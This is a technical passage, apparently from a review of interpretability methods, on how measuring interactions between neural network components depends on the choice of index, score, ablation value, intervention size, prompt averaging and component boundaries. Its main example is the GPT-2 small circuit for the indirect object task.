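The paper's main claim is that standard activation patching misses heads with strong interactions. Its evidence is that name movers 9.9 and 10.0 have S values of 0.586 and 1.018, but gains of −0.052 and −0.235 when the other nine heads are missing. The paper treats these gains as activation patching scores. However, they measure the effect of restoring one head to a network without the other nine, while the usual ablation experiment removes one head from an intact network. Given how the circuit works, restoring a name mover alone should give a poor result, because without S-inhibition heads to steer it away from "John", it should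 not strongly favour "Mary". The 1,024 runs include the ten ordinary single ablations, but the paper does not report them separately, so it doesn't show that single ablations would have missed the same heads.

The label "redundancy" can also mislead, because a negative interaction need not mean that two components do the same job. In the larger run, negative name movers and S-inhibition heads have strongly negative interactions, with an average synergy minus redundancy of about −0.88. Negative name mover 10.7 raises the logit difference by 1.05 when the other 25 heads are missing, but lowers it by 2.02 in its worst background. This is likely because it lowers the logit of whichever name it attends to, and S-inhibition heads steer it towards the right answer. That would be interference, as with the component N that lowers the score only while A is present.

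### Choosing an index

The appropriate index depends on what the analyst wants to know:

| Purpose | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Find out what happens when a few components fail in an otherwise intact network | Damage and its interactions, or averages with p close to 1 |
| Divide the network's whole score among components | Shapley value |
| Divide the whole score among components and pairs | Faith-Shap |
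| Predict the score when about half of the components are missing | Banzhaf values, with Banzhaf-type pair terms if needed |
| Find out how one component's credit depends on another | Shapley or Banzhaf interaction |
| Find out what a few components can do without the rest | Möbius coefficients, or Shapley–Taylor below its maximum order |

The standard indices give very little weight to the intact network, which is the one people use. If the players are the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a head's Shapley value gives a weight of 1/144 to the damage from ablating that head in the intact network. About 90% of the weight falls on networks in which more than a tenth of the other heads are missing. For a pair of heads, the interaction in the intact network has a weight of 1/143 in the Shapley interaction index, about 1/3,500 in Faith-Shap, 1/10,296 in Shapley–Taylor and effectively zero in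 the Banzhaf interaction index.

Aghilar and colleagues defend measurements on unusual, partly masked inputs by defining the quantity they want to measure as the result of the intervention, however atypical the input. This definition answers the objection that the result is a poor estimate of something else, but it gives no reason to expect that an average over badly damaged networks will describe the working network.

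Accuracy also depends on whether the masks used for testing resemble those used to compute the index. *SPEX* removed words from film reviews and used the resulting attributions to predict a classifier's output. For reviews of 8 to 15 words, Banzhaf values had an R² of 0.84 and Shapley values 0.62. For reviews of 128 to 255 words, the figures were 0.63 and −3.94. The test weighted all masks equally, which favors Banzhaf values because they come from the additive model that fits best under that weighting. They don't have this advantage when the test masks remove only a few words.

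One remedy is to choose the keep-probability deliberately. *Faith-Shap* proves that its regression still satisfies the dummy axiom if the weights correspond to keeping each component independently with any probability p between 0 and 1. With a maximum order of 2, the pair coefficient is then D(p). At p = 0.9, A still gets some credit in the three-component network, and its interaction with B is still −2. However, this gives up efficiency, so the coefficients no longer have to add up to the whole score. If three components can each do the same job worth 2 points, single and pairwise ablations of the intact network miss the redundancy, but the pair coefficient is −2(1 − p), or −0.2 at p = 0.9.

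Another remedy is to limit the set of players. Butler and colleagues studied the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct three layers at a time. They zeroed the outputs of missing heads and left the other layers intact, so random masks removed about half of the heads in three layers rather than half of those in the whole model. They used the results to choose which heads to prune when the model answered history questions. Pruning requires predictions about networks with many heads missing, and their model with interactions gave better sets of heads than an additive one. Interactions, especially those within a layer, accounted for more of the variation in the deeper layers.

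## How measurement choices create or hide interactions

Every measure described so far starts from a table of scores, which depends on five choices by the experimenter: which score to record, what value replaces an ablated component's output, how far to move the output towards that value, which prompts to average over, and where one component ends and the next begins. Changing any one of these can create an interaction, remove it or reverse its sign, even though the network stays the same. A claim that two components interact is therefore incomplete unless it specifies all five choices.

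### Logits, probabilities and loss

Suppose a network chooses between two answers with a logit difference of 4 in favour of the right one, and components A and B each contribute 2. Ablating either leaves 2 and ablating both leaves 0, so their effects on the logit difference are exactly additive. The probability of the right answer is 1/(1 + e^(−logit difference)), which falls from 0.98 to 0.88 with one component ablated and to 0.50 with both. Ablating either component alone lowers the probability by 0.10 and ablating both lowers it by 0.48, so the interaction is 0.48 − (0.10 + 0.10) = +0.28. This interaction comes entirely from converting the logit difference to a probability, because the probability curve is nearly flat close to 1 and steep around one half.

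Larger contributions give different answers, although the pair stays additive in logits throughout. Loss here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability.

| Each component contributes | Logit difference with none, one and both ablated | Interaction in logits | Interaction in probability | Interaction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 2, 0 | 0 | +0.28 | +0.46 |
| 4 | 4, 0, −4 | 0 | 0 | +2.65 |
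| 6 | 4, −2, −8 | 0 | −0.74 | +3.76 |

Loss rises more and more steeply as the logit difference falls, so two helpful components that are additive in logits always look super-additive in loss. The effect is more extreme with accuracy. Suppose each component contributes 3 to a logit difference that starts between 3 and 6. The network is still right after either component is ablated, but wrong after both are. Accuracy on that example therefore falls by 0 for each single ablation and by 1 for the joint ablation, which is the pattern a perfect backup pair would produce.

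A score can also hide an interaction. If ablating each component alone lowered the logit by 2 but ablating both lowered it by only 2.74, their effects would be sub-additive by 1.26 in logits but additive in probability.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) shows how much the choice of score matters. In its experiment, MLP outputs were patched in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, while the model recalled facts. The ratio measuring how strongly the effects concentrated on the subject's last token was 4.33 using probability and 1.22 using logit difference. The paper also warns that probability can miss components that work against the right answer. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) explains that this happens because an answer's logit can fall well below average, but its probability cannot fall below zero.

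Logit difference is usually the better score for working out how components are connected, but not always for predicting what a network will do. Someone who wants to know whether a damaged network still refuses a request, or how much worse it predicts text, cares about probability or loss, and then the +0.28 is a real consequence of losing both components. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly consider accuracy a poor fit for exploring a network but often the right measure for confirming a result.

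### Global epistasis and the geneticists' remedy

Geneticists have the same problem, usually without knowing the curve. In *Functional bottlenecks can emerge from non-epistatic underlying traits*, Schulte, Alqatari and colleagues (2025) describe two kinds of epistasis, or interaction between mutations. In global epistasis, mutations add up on a hidden trait E, and the measured quantity is a nonlinear function φ(E). In network epistasis, no choice of φ makes the effects additive. They recommend first explaining as much as possible with a single curve, then fitting interactions to what remains.

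Correcting for a nonlinear scale can remove much apparent epistasis, but often not all of it. In *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, Sailer and Harms (2017) reanalysed seven experiments that had reported higher-order interactions. Five had a nonlinear scale. After correcting for it, Sailer and Harms still found statistically significant higher-order epistasis in all seven.

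The main risk is that the curve absorbs interactions that belong to particular pairs. Dupic and colleagues point out that a global curve can always capture specific interactions and vice versa, so a good fit doesn't show which description is right. Schulte and colleagues add that researchers still disagree about how to infer φ, and that results can depend on the choice. *MoCHI*, a software package for mutation data, fits the curve and the pair interactions at the same time, which at least avoids fitting the curve first and leaving the pair interactions to explain only what remains.

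An increasing curve φ cannot produce sign epistasis, because a mutation that lowers E then lowers the measured score in every background. Tzanakakis and colleagues found that the effect of ablating row 749 of SmolLM2-1.7B reverses once row 161 has been ablated, so no increasing rescaling of the loss could make the two rows additive. Magnitude epistasis in a single pair is much weaker evidence of a real interaction, because some increasing curve will always make one such pair additive. The test is whether the same curve makes many pairs additive. If a shared curve is the whole explanation, two pairs with equal single damages must have equal joint damages.

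When the score is a probability or a loss, the experimenter knows the nonlinear function that converts logits to the score and can undo it. Saturation inside the network is harder to undo, and the genetic methods are more useful there.

### The replacement value

Let two components produce the numbers x and y, and let the score be their product, xy. If ablation replaces x with r and y with s, the interaction is

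d(i, j) − d(i) − d(j) = (xy − rs) − (xy − ry) − (xy − xs) = −(x − r)(y − s).

The measured interaction depends on the replacement values as much as on the activations. Suppose a network multiplies the outputs of two components, x and y. On some prompt x = 3 and y = 1, and both average 2 over all prompts. Replacing the outputs with zero gives an interaction of −3, as in a serial pair, while replacing them with their averages gives +1. An experimenter who reports only the sign would therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same network on the same prompt, depending on the replacement values.

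Ablation commonly replaces a component's output with one of four values. Zero ablation is the simplest, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is not inherently neutral for a component. Mean ablation uses the component's average output, and resample ablation uses a randomly drawn one. Counterfactual ablation uses the output on a matched input, such as the same sentence with different names, so it preserves whatever the two inputs have in common.

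Li and Janson argue that all of these ablation methods can do harm in two ways. Deletion removes information the network needed, and spoofing inserts wrong or contradictory information. For example, a classifier with two possible inputs might rely entirely on one component to tell them apart. With that information deleted, it should give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's output for the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

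Li and Janson's alternative, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. No input-independent replacement can do less damage, because the expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest value. They compared the methods on every head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small in the indirect object task, measuring damage as the divergence between the ablated and original predictions.

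| Replacement | Average damage | Optimal damage as a share of this damage, median component |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% |

For a typical component, about nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation is avoidable without giving the network any more information about the input. The most important component can still be the same under different ablation methods. *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked 24 groups of components in GPT-2 small by their role in recalling facts, using swapped, zeroed and averaged activations in turn, and the first MLP layer came top each time.

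Optimal ablation is harder to apply to interactions because the best constant for A may depend on B being intact. If the experimenter keeps that constant when ablating both, spoofing returns in the joint run. If the experimenter finds new constants for the pair, "ablating A" means something different in the joint run than in the run that ablates A alone. Li and Janson face the same difficulty when searching for circuits, because finding new constants for every candidate would take too long.

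*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) gives one of the few direct comparisons of interactions under two replacement values. Erramilli ablated whole groups of heads from the circuit for the indirect object task, using eight kinds of prompt, and measured the damage to the logit difference.

| Groups | Interaction, mean ablation | Interaction, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers and backup name movers | +1.08 | +1.27 |
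| Name movers and negative name movers | +1.83 | +1.68 |
| Backup and negative name movers | +0.50 | +0.52 |
| All three groups (third order) | +0.32 | +0.60 |

The pairwise interactions keep their signs and order, but the third-order term nearly doubles. The single damages are less stable. Erramilli's figures imply that removing the three name movers lowers the logit difference by 0.30 under mean ablation and raises it by about 0.12 under zero ablation. Someone using only zero ablation would conclude that these heads slightly hinder the right answer, even though they write it.

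With resampling, the measured interaction also depends on whether the replacements for both components come from the same input. If they do, they keep their usual correlation, which in the product example shifts the average interaction by minus the covariance of x and y. Drawing them from different inputs removes the shift. Gong and colleagues draw one replacement per head and reuse it whether or not the other head is ablated, as in diamond sampling.

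Harsher replacements also make claims about circuits harder to support. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that a circuit was much less likely to survive when the researchers replaced everything outside it with values from the whole range seen in pretraining than when they used averages.

### States the network never meets

An ablation gives later layers a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Li and Janson argue that this is nearly unavoidable because the other neurons in a layer almost determine the value of any one neuron, so changing one alone creates an impossible combination. The important question is how the later layers process that combination.

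*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes harmless departures from natural activations from "pernicious" ones. A departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, which is a unit or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs. In the paper's smallest example, a network assigns an input to class A when the sum of three units is positive. Adding the average difference between the classes to an input from class B flips the decision to A, as intended. But for one of the two class-B inputs, the positive sum comes entirely from the third unit, which no natural input activates.

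Hidden pathways matter especially for interactions, because ablating two components moves the stream further than ablating one. Suppose components A and B normally write a = 1 and b = 1, and a later unit outputs max(0, 0.5 − a − b). The unit outputs 0 in the intact network, where a + b = 2, and with only one component ablated, where a + b = 1. With both ablated, it outputs 0.5. The experimenter then measures an interaction produced by a unit that is inactive in the intact network.

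In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers could detect such cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters and checked that the pathways stayed silent on every test prompt. They then ran about 1.4 million interventions, mostly attempts to switch the model's answer by changing its internal state. By turning off the planted pathways, they could tell which successes had depended on them.

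Distance from natural activations failed to identify successes that came from the wrong mechanism. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at separating these successes from genuine ones, where 0.5 is guessing, because the wrong-mechanism cases tended to be closer to natural activations. A better test clamped later neurons to the range they occupy in natural runs with the same answer and measured how much of the decision disappeared. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

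The same test on unmodified models is fairly reassuring about standard interventions, since at most 0.8% of the successful ones relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. One exception was a search method that Liu and Chen barred from using the most natural directions. In one model and task, about 30% of its successes looked suspicious. Their check would also miss nearly all pathways made of unusual combinations, since it detected at most 2.6% of the planted ones. The experiments changed the stream at only one position in one layer, so they give little information about ablating a dozen heads at once, which is a much larger disturbance.

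Clamping could be a useful check on a joint ablation, but it can't cleanly separate artefacts from backups, because a backup that compensates for a missing component may also leave its normal range.

### Layer normalisation

Two components can interact even if neither takes the other's output as input. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) expresses a token's logit as a sum over components, with every term divided by ρ, the length of the final residual stream. Removing any component changes ρ and so rescales every other component's contribution.

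Suppose three components write in directions at right angles to one another. K writes 2 in the direction of the correct answer, A writes 2 in a second direction and B writes 1 in a third. Their sum has length ρ = √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. If the normalisation layer's learned gain is a constant factor of 3, the logit is 3 × 2/ρ = 2.

| Ablated | ρ | Logit | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3 | 2.00 | 0 |
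| A | √5 | 2.68 | −0.68 |
| B | √8 | 2.12 | −0.12 |
| A and B | 2 | 3.00 | −1.00 |

A and B write nothing towards the answer, but ablating either raises its logit, and the pair has an interaction of −0.20. Using a logit difference doesn't remove these effects, because both logits are divided by the normalisation scale ρ. Holding ρ at its value in the intact model removes both the individual effects and the interaction. The normalisation step before every layer couples components in the same way, and this coupling is one cause of self-repair.

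### The size of the intervention

An experimenter can also move a component only part of the way, replacing its output x with (1 − t)x + tr, where t runs from 0 (intact) to 1 (fully ablated). This is partial ablation. If i moves by a fraction s and j by a fraction t, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

score ≈ intact score + gᵢs + gⱼt + ½hᵢᵢs² + ½hⱼⱼt² + hᵢⱼst,

where the g's are slopes and the h's are curvatures. Subtracting the single damages from the joint damage cancels every term except the last. With s = t, the interaction is −hᵢⱼt².

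When an intervention is scaled to a fraction t of its full strength, the damage from ablating one component shrinks roughly in proportion to t, and interactions shrink in proportion to t². At a tenth of full strength, the damage is about a tenth of its full size and an interaction about a hundredth. This is why methods based on gradients, which describe infinitesimal changes, can make a network look additive, and why additive predictions get worse as interventions grow. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive the corresponding bound for activation patching. The effects of very small interventions are harder to measure, because measurement error stays the same size while the effect shrinks. Erramilli shows that the best intervention size balances measurement error against the error that grows with the intervention.

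When additive predictions are less accurate for larger interventions, the added error need not come from interactions between specific pairs of components. In a small transformer, Erramilli found that additive predictions from gradients had an average R² of 0.94 on held-out interventions of size 5 and 0.82 at size 8. Multiplying all the size 8 predictions by one fitted constant raised R² to 0.96. Most of the error at size 8 therefore came from saturation shared by the components, which is similar to global epistasis.

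The expansion fails where the network has thresholds. The unit max(0, 0.5 − a − b) outputs zero until both components have lost more than three quarters of their output, so the interaction is exactly zero up to t = 0.75. Rows 264 and 294 of DNABERT-2 may be a real example, since most of their interaction appears only near full ablation.

### Averaging over prompts

Interactions are sums and differences of scores, so the interaction in the average score equals the average of the interactions on each prompt. Averaging can hide an interaction, but it can't create one if no prompt has one. In the product example, the average interaction under mean ablation is minus the covariance of x and y, which is zero when they are uncorrelated, even if they interact on every prompt.

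Averaging over prompts that use different mechanisms can also hide interactions. Suppose A and B back each other up on half of the prompts, so ablating either alone causes no damage and ablating both causes a damage of 2. On the other half they work in series, so ablating either or both causes a damage of 2. The average damage is then 1 for A, 1 for B and 2 for both, the same as for two independent components that each contribute 1. Erramilli warns that an average over diverse prompts can blend distinct mechanisms and describe none of them accurately. Plotting the interaction for each prompt would show two clusters, at +2 and −2.

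### Splitting and merging components

Interactions depend on what the experimenter counts as one component. If A and B in the three-component network are treated as a single unit, ablating that unit causes a damage of 2, ablating C causes a damage of 1, and ablating both causes a damage of 3. The network is now additive because the interaction between A and B is included in the merged unit's damage.

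Changing the directions being ablated can also create or hide an interaction, even if the number of components stays the same. Suppose the score is xy, a pure interaction between x and y. Let u = (x + y)/2 and v = (x − y)/2. Then xy = u² − v², so u and v contribute separately. Ablating both changes the score by exactly the sum of the changes from ablating each, whatever constants replace them.

Erramilli showed that whether an interaction appears can depend on how the network's internal state is described. He used Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformers, so the algorithm inside each network was known. His programs detected the symbol A followed by the symbol B. When the description included a finished "AB" detector, an additive model predicted the result perfectly. When it included only "the previous symbol is A" and "the current symbol is B", an additive model explained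 about half of the variance, and adding the product of the two restored a perfect fit.

Heads and MLP layers are convenient units because the architecture defines them, but a network may use directions that span several heads. GPT-2's heads could therefore interact strongly while some other set of units in the same model hardly interacts, and both descriptions would be correct.

### Checks for a claimed interaction

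A claimed interaction that fails one of these checks may still be real, but the claim then has to be narrower.

- Publish all four scores behind each pairwise interaction (intact, each component ablated, both ablated), in logits as well as in probability or loss. Readers can then see whether the interaction depends on the scale.
- Repeat the measurement with at least two replacement values, and reuse the same random draws in all the runs that enter one interaction.
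- Hold the normalisation scale at its intact value, to see how much of the interaction comes from changes in ρ.
- Measure at several strengths. An interaction that falls to about a quarter at half strength fits ordinary curvature. One that appears only near full ablation suggests a threshold, and calls for a check on whether later neurons have left their natural range.
- Show how the interaction varies between prompts. In Erramilli's study, the three pairs of groups had the same order in all eight prompt conditions, under both replacement values.
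- Try a coarser or finer division into components, and say which conclusions survive.
- Test the claim on held-out ablations, including unfavourable ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits weight matrices into small parts and requires that a network keep its output when any mixture of the supposedly unimportant parts is partly or fully removed. It draws some masks at random and searches for others that do as much damage as possible, because removing all the parts together can leave the output unchanged when removing only some of them would not.

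## Interactions hidden in single-component activation patching

The effect of patching a single component depends on what the rest of the network is doing, so the experiment measures an interaction between the two. Researchers can patch in two directions, which test the same component with the rest of the network in two different states. The difference between the results shows how much that state matters.

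### Noising and denoising

Patching needs two prompts. The clean prompt is one the network completes correctly, such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The corrupted prompt is similar but lacks the information under study. For example, it might replace "Mary" and both uses of "John" with three new names.

In noising, the experimenter runs the clean prompt, inserts one component's activation from the corrupted prompt, and measures how far the score falls. In denoising, the experimenter runs the corrupted prompt, inserts the component's clean activation, and measures how far the score rises. Noising is a form of ablation, which researchers usually use to rank components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether a component is necessary to maintain a behaviour. Denoising tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it, and a component can pass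 either test while failing the other.

They illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion, so noising finds both. Denoising the head alone does not restore "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Denoising the neuron does, because its clean activation already reflects the head's output. The effect measured by denoising a late component therefore includes the contribution of everything earlier that shaped its output.

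### The route around the patched component

Vaidyanathan and colleagues analyse the gap between the two directions with causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. The method is harder to apply when the cause can also reach the outcome by another route, as it always can in a transformer. Patching a head changes only that head's term in the residual stream. The rest of the stream, called the bypass, still comes from the original prompt and contains the outputs of earlier layers and of the other heads in the same layer. An MLP layer also has a bypass, because the stream carries the layer's input past it. Later layers process the component's output and the bypass together, so the effect of changing one depends on the other.

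Measuring this dependence takes four runs:

| Run | Bypass comes from | Component's output comes from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean prompt | clean prompt | Y₁₁ |
| Noising | clean prompt | corrupted prompt | Y₁₀ |
| Denoising | corrupted prompt | clean prompt | Y₀₁ |
| Corrupted | corrupted prompt | corrupted prompt | Y₀₀ |

The noising effect is Y₁₁ − Y₁₀, which statisticians call the natural indirect effect. The denoising effect is Y₀₁ − Y₀₀, the pure indirect effect. Subtracting the second from the first gives the mediated interaction:

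INT = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀,

so that

noising effect = pure effect + INT.

INT is the discrete derivative from game theory, with the component and its bypass as the two players. Its sign is therefore opposite to that of an interaction measured on damage. INT is negative if something in the bypass can substitute for the component, and positive if the component is useful only in combination with something in the bypass.

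The pure effect is a component's effect when the other components' activations come from the corrupted prompt, and the noising effect is its effect when they come from the clean prompt. The name "pure" does not mean that the first measurement is the correct one.

### When the mediated interaction vanishes

Let δ_M be the difference between the component's outputs on the two prompts, and δ_B the difference between the bypasses. The four runs place the stream at the four corners of a parallelogram with sides δ_M and δ_B. INT measures how much the effect of moving along one side changes after a move along the other. If the score is a smooth function of the stream, this depends on the function's curvature:

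INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B and |INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖H‖.

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, H̄ is its average over the parallelogram, and max ‖H‖ is the strongest curvature in any direction at any point of the parallelogram. For example, suppose the score is the product of two entries in the stream, the component changes one entry by 3, and the bypass changes the other by 2. Then the strongest curvature is 1 and INT is 3 × 2 = 6, the largest value the bound allows.

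INT is zero if either the component or its bypass is the same on both prompts. It is also zero if the effects of moving along the two sides add up throughout the parallelogram, as they do when the score is a linear function of the stream plus a constant. Otherwise the bound only limits the size of INT, so very different prompts can still produce a small interaction. A large interaction from nearly identical prompts would require extreme curvature.

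Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested six heads from the circuit for the indirect object task by moving each one gradually towards its corrupted output. INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance. When two components are weakened together, their interaction grows with the square of the intervention's strength, but here only one of the two changes varied in size.

They also ranked attention heads by their noising and pure effects in GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.10 to 0.996 across tasks and models. The first version of the paper links the agreement to how similar the prompts are. It reports a correlation of 0.989 for a grammar task in which one word changes from singular to plural. For the indirect object task in GPT-2, it reports 0.919 when the names trade places and 0.509 when new names replace them all.

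A low rank correlation may overstate the disagreement between the two directions, because it gives equal weight to the order of heads that hardly matter. In the indirect object task, the head ranked 32nd by pure effect has an effect of +0.006, and the head ranked 123rd has an effect of −0.008. More than 90 of the 144 heads are therefore nearly tied, and tiny differences can reorder them. A better test is whether the two directions disagree about heads with large effects.

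### Heads that each direction misses

Pure effects and noising effects rank the heads differently. Head 9.9, a name mover, has a pure effect of 2.575 on the logit difference, the largest of all 144 heads. Its INT is −2.281, so its noising effect is only 0.294, which ranks 12th. Head 9.6, another name mover, has the second-largest pure effect, 1.085. But its INT is −1.558, so noising it raises the logit difference by 0.473, and it ranks 142nd by noising effect. A researcher who used noising alone would conclude that head 9.6 works against the right answer.

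S-inhibition head 8.6 shows the reverse. It has the largest noising effect of any head, 1.214, but its pure effect is −0.021, which ranks 133rd.

The table shows how many of the circuit's 26 heads are among the top 26 in each ranking, counted from Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results for individual heads.

| Group | Heads | In top 26 by noising | In top 26 by denoising | Range of INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
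| Name movers | 3 | 2 | 3 | −2.28 to −0.44 |
| Backup name movers | 8 | 4 | 7 | −0.37 to +0.18 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 4 | 3 | +0.38 to +1.24 |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | 3 | 0 | +0.18 to +0.54 |
| Induction | 4 | 4 | 1 | +0.11 to +1.06 |
| Previous-token | 2 | 2 | 0 | +0.07 to +0.45 |
| Negative name movers | 2 | 0 | 0 | +0.02 to +0.37 |
| Total | 26 | 19 | 14 | |

Noising misses half of the backup name movers, and denoising misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name. Together the two lists contain 23 of the 26 heads. The other three (the two negative name movers and backup head 11.2) have clearly negative effects in both directions, so they are at the bottom of both rankings. Ranking heads by absolute effect size would make them easy to find.

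Denoising does badly on the earlier heads partly because the names in the corrupted prompt are all new, so "Mary" normally doesn't appear in it. Restoring an S-inhibition head can steer the name movers to a different position, but there is no "Mary" there to copy. A name mover's clean output already contains "Mary", so restoring that output works immediately. With a different corrupted prompt, the same heads could have quite different pure effects. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt this sentence, each testing for different information, and advise trying more than one.

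These results also include the ordinary single-head effects missing from the study by Aghilar and colleagues. That study reports that heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11 are nearly invisible to activation patching, but they rank 12th, 10th and 7th out of 144 heads by the effect of noising. Denoising gives 9.9 the largest effect in the network because it inserts the output 9.9 produced with the other heads' contributions. Aghilar and colleagues instead let 9.9 compute a new output without those contributions.

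### Patching several components together

A researcher who has ranked components usually goes on to ablate several of them together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that for a set C of components,

joint noising effect of C = Σ pure effects + Σ INT + Σ cross-interactions.

The first two sums contain one term for each component and together equal the sum of the single noising effects. The last sum has a term for every pair, triple and larger subset of C. It is the Möbius expansion of damage from epistasis, so a cross-interaction between two components is the ordinary pairwise interaction. Patching single components, in either direction, cannot measure these terms.

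In the indirect object task, ablating the 26 circuit heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads after the circuit therefore raises the logit difference by 1.07. Those 118 heads may still be responding to "John", which occurs twice in the sentence, while a network with every head ablated has little basis for favouring either name. Ablating some of the heads can thus lower the logit difference more than ablating all of them.

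The pairwise interactions mostly agree with the description of the circuit. As it predicts, all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head have negative interactions, the strongest of which is −0.503 for heads 8.6 and 5.5. All 8 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover have positive interactions, up to +0.630 for heads 8.6 and 10.7. The negative values sum to −3.49 and the positive ones to +2.62, so adding them together would cancel most of the interaction.

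The results for the backup name movers are more surprising. If they take over from the name movers, ablating a backup should do more damage when the three name movers are also ablated. The table compares the effect of ablating a backup with the name movers intact and with them ablated.

| Backup head | Damage in the intact network | Damage with name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |
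| 9.0 | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| 10.1 | 0.110 | 0.127 | +0.017 |
| 9.7 | 0.336 | 0.364 | +0.028 |
| 11.9 | 0.045 | 0.111 | +0.066 |
| 10.6 | 0.177 | 0.274 | +0.097 |
| 10.2 | 0.052 | 0.312 | +0.260 |
| 11.2 | −0.359 | 0.237 | +0.596 |

Heads 10.10, 9.0 and 10.1 hardly respond, although Wang and colleagues found that all three behave much like ordinary name movers. About four fifths of the total change comes from 10.2 and 11.2. Head 11.2, which normally favours "John", even switches from lowering the score to raising it. The term "backup" therefore describes the group as a whole better than it describes some of the individual heads.

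Gong and colleagues found strong interactions between name movers and backups as groups, which is compatible with this uneven pattern. They also found that the effects of the three name movers are nearly additive: ablating them together lowered the score by 0.28, close to the 0.30 predicted by summing the drops from ablating each one alone. When the backups were ablated as well, the effects were strongly non-additive, while those of a random set of the same size were roughly additive.

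The early MLP layers of GPT-2 small provide a test where less is known in advance. In the task of completing a span of years, these layers were originally thought to mostly form a chain, which would make the damage from ablating them sub-additive. MLP 0 fits, with interactions of −0.286, −0.391 and −0.361 with MLPs 1, 2 and 3. MLPs 1 and 3 fit weakly, at −0.039. But MLP 2 is super-additive with MLP 1 and also with MLP 3 (+0.134). All six signs stay the same when resampled activations replace the averages. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that MLP 2 partly compensates for MLPs 1 and 3. That is plausible, but the S-inhibition heads and negative name movers also have positive interactions, even though they do different jobs.

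### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference between noising and denoising with logic gates, and Chen and colleagues turn the idea into a method for finding circuits. AND gates are serial arrangements, OR gates are backup arrangements and ADDER gates are independent ones. With an intact score of 2 and two inputs, A and B:

| Gate | Noising effect of A | Denoising effect of A | INT |
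|---|---|---|---|
| ADDER | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| AND | 2 | 0 | +2 |

Noising therefore finds every input to an AND or ADDER gate, and denoising finds every input to an OR or ADDER gate.

Which components are found also depends on the search procedure. A greedy search that uses noising tests connections in turn and leaves a connection corrupted if corrupting it makes little difference. At an OR gate with inputs A and B, it corrupts A first, and because this has little effect, it discards A. Corrupting B as well then changes the output sharply, so it keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A instead. Methods that estimate every effect from gradients miss both inputs, because they test each one with the other intact.

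The usual standard of success, finding a small circuit that still works, is a problem because it rewards leaving out redundant parts. The smallest circuit that preserves a behaviour needs all the inputs to AND and ADDER gates but only one input to each OR gate. By contrast, the smallest set whose removal destroys the behaviour needs all the inputs to OR and ADDER gates but only one input to each AND gate.

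When parts are redundant, the choice of which one a circuit search keeps can be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues used a method called EdgePruning to extract 30 circuits for the indirect object task with different random seeds. With 1,000 connections per circuit, pairs of circuits found by noising differed in about 90 more connections than pairs found by combining noising and denoising. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a similar problem in five Pythia models that had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. They extracted 75 circuits using common and rare tokens. The circuits looked specialised for different tokens, but connections found with one kind of token generally worked with the others. In the models above 70 million parameters, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues suggest that redundant routes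 make many connections individually dispensable, so small differences determine which ones a search keeps.

Chen and colleagues label a connection AND if only the noising search finds it, OR if only the denoising search finds it, and ADDER if both do. In GPT-2's circuit for the indirect object task, AND gates mostly combine heads with different roles, while OR gates combine heads with the same role, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. The three name movers feed the output through an ADDER, which agrees with the nearly additive damage that Gong and colleagues measured.

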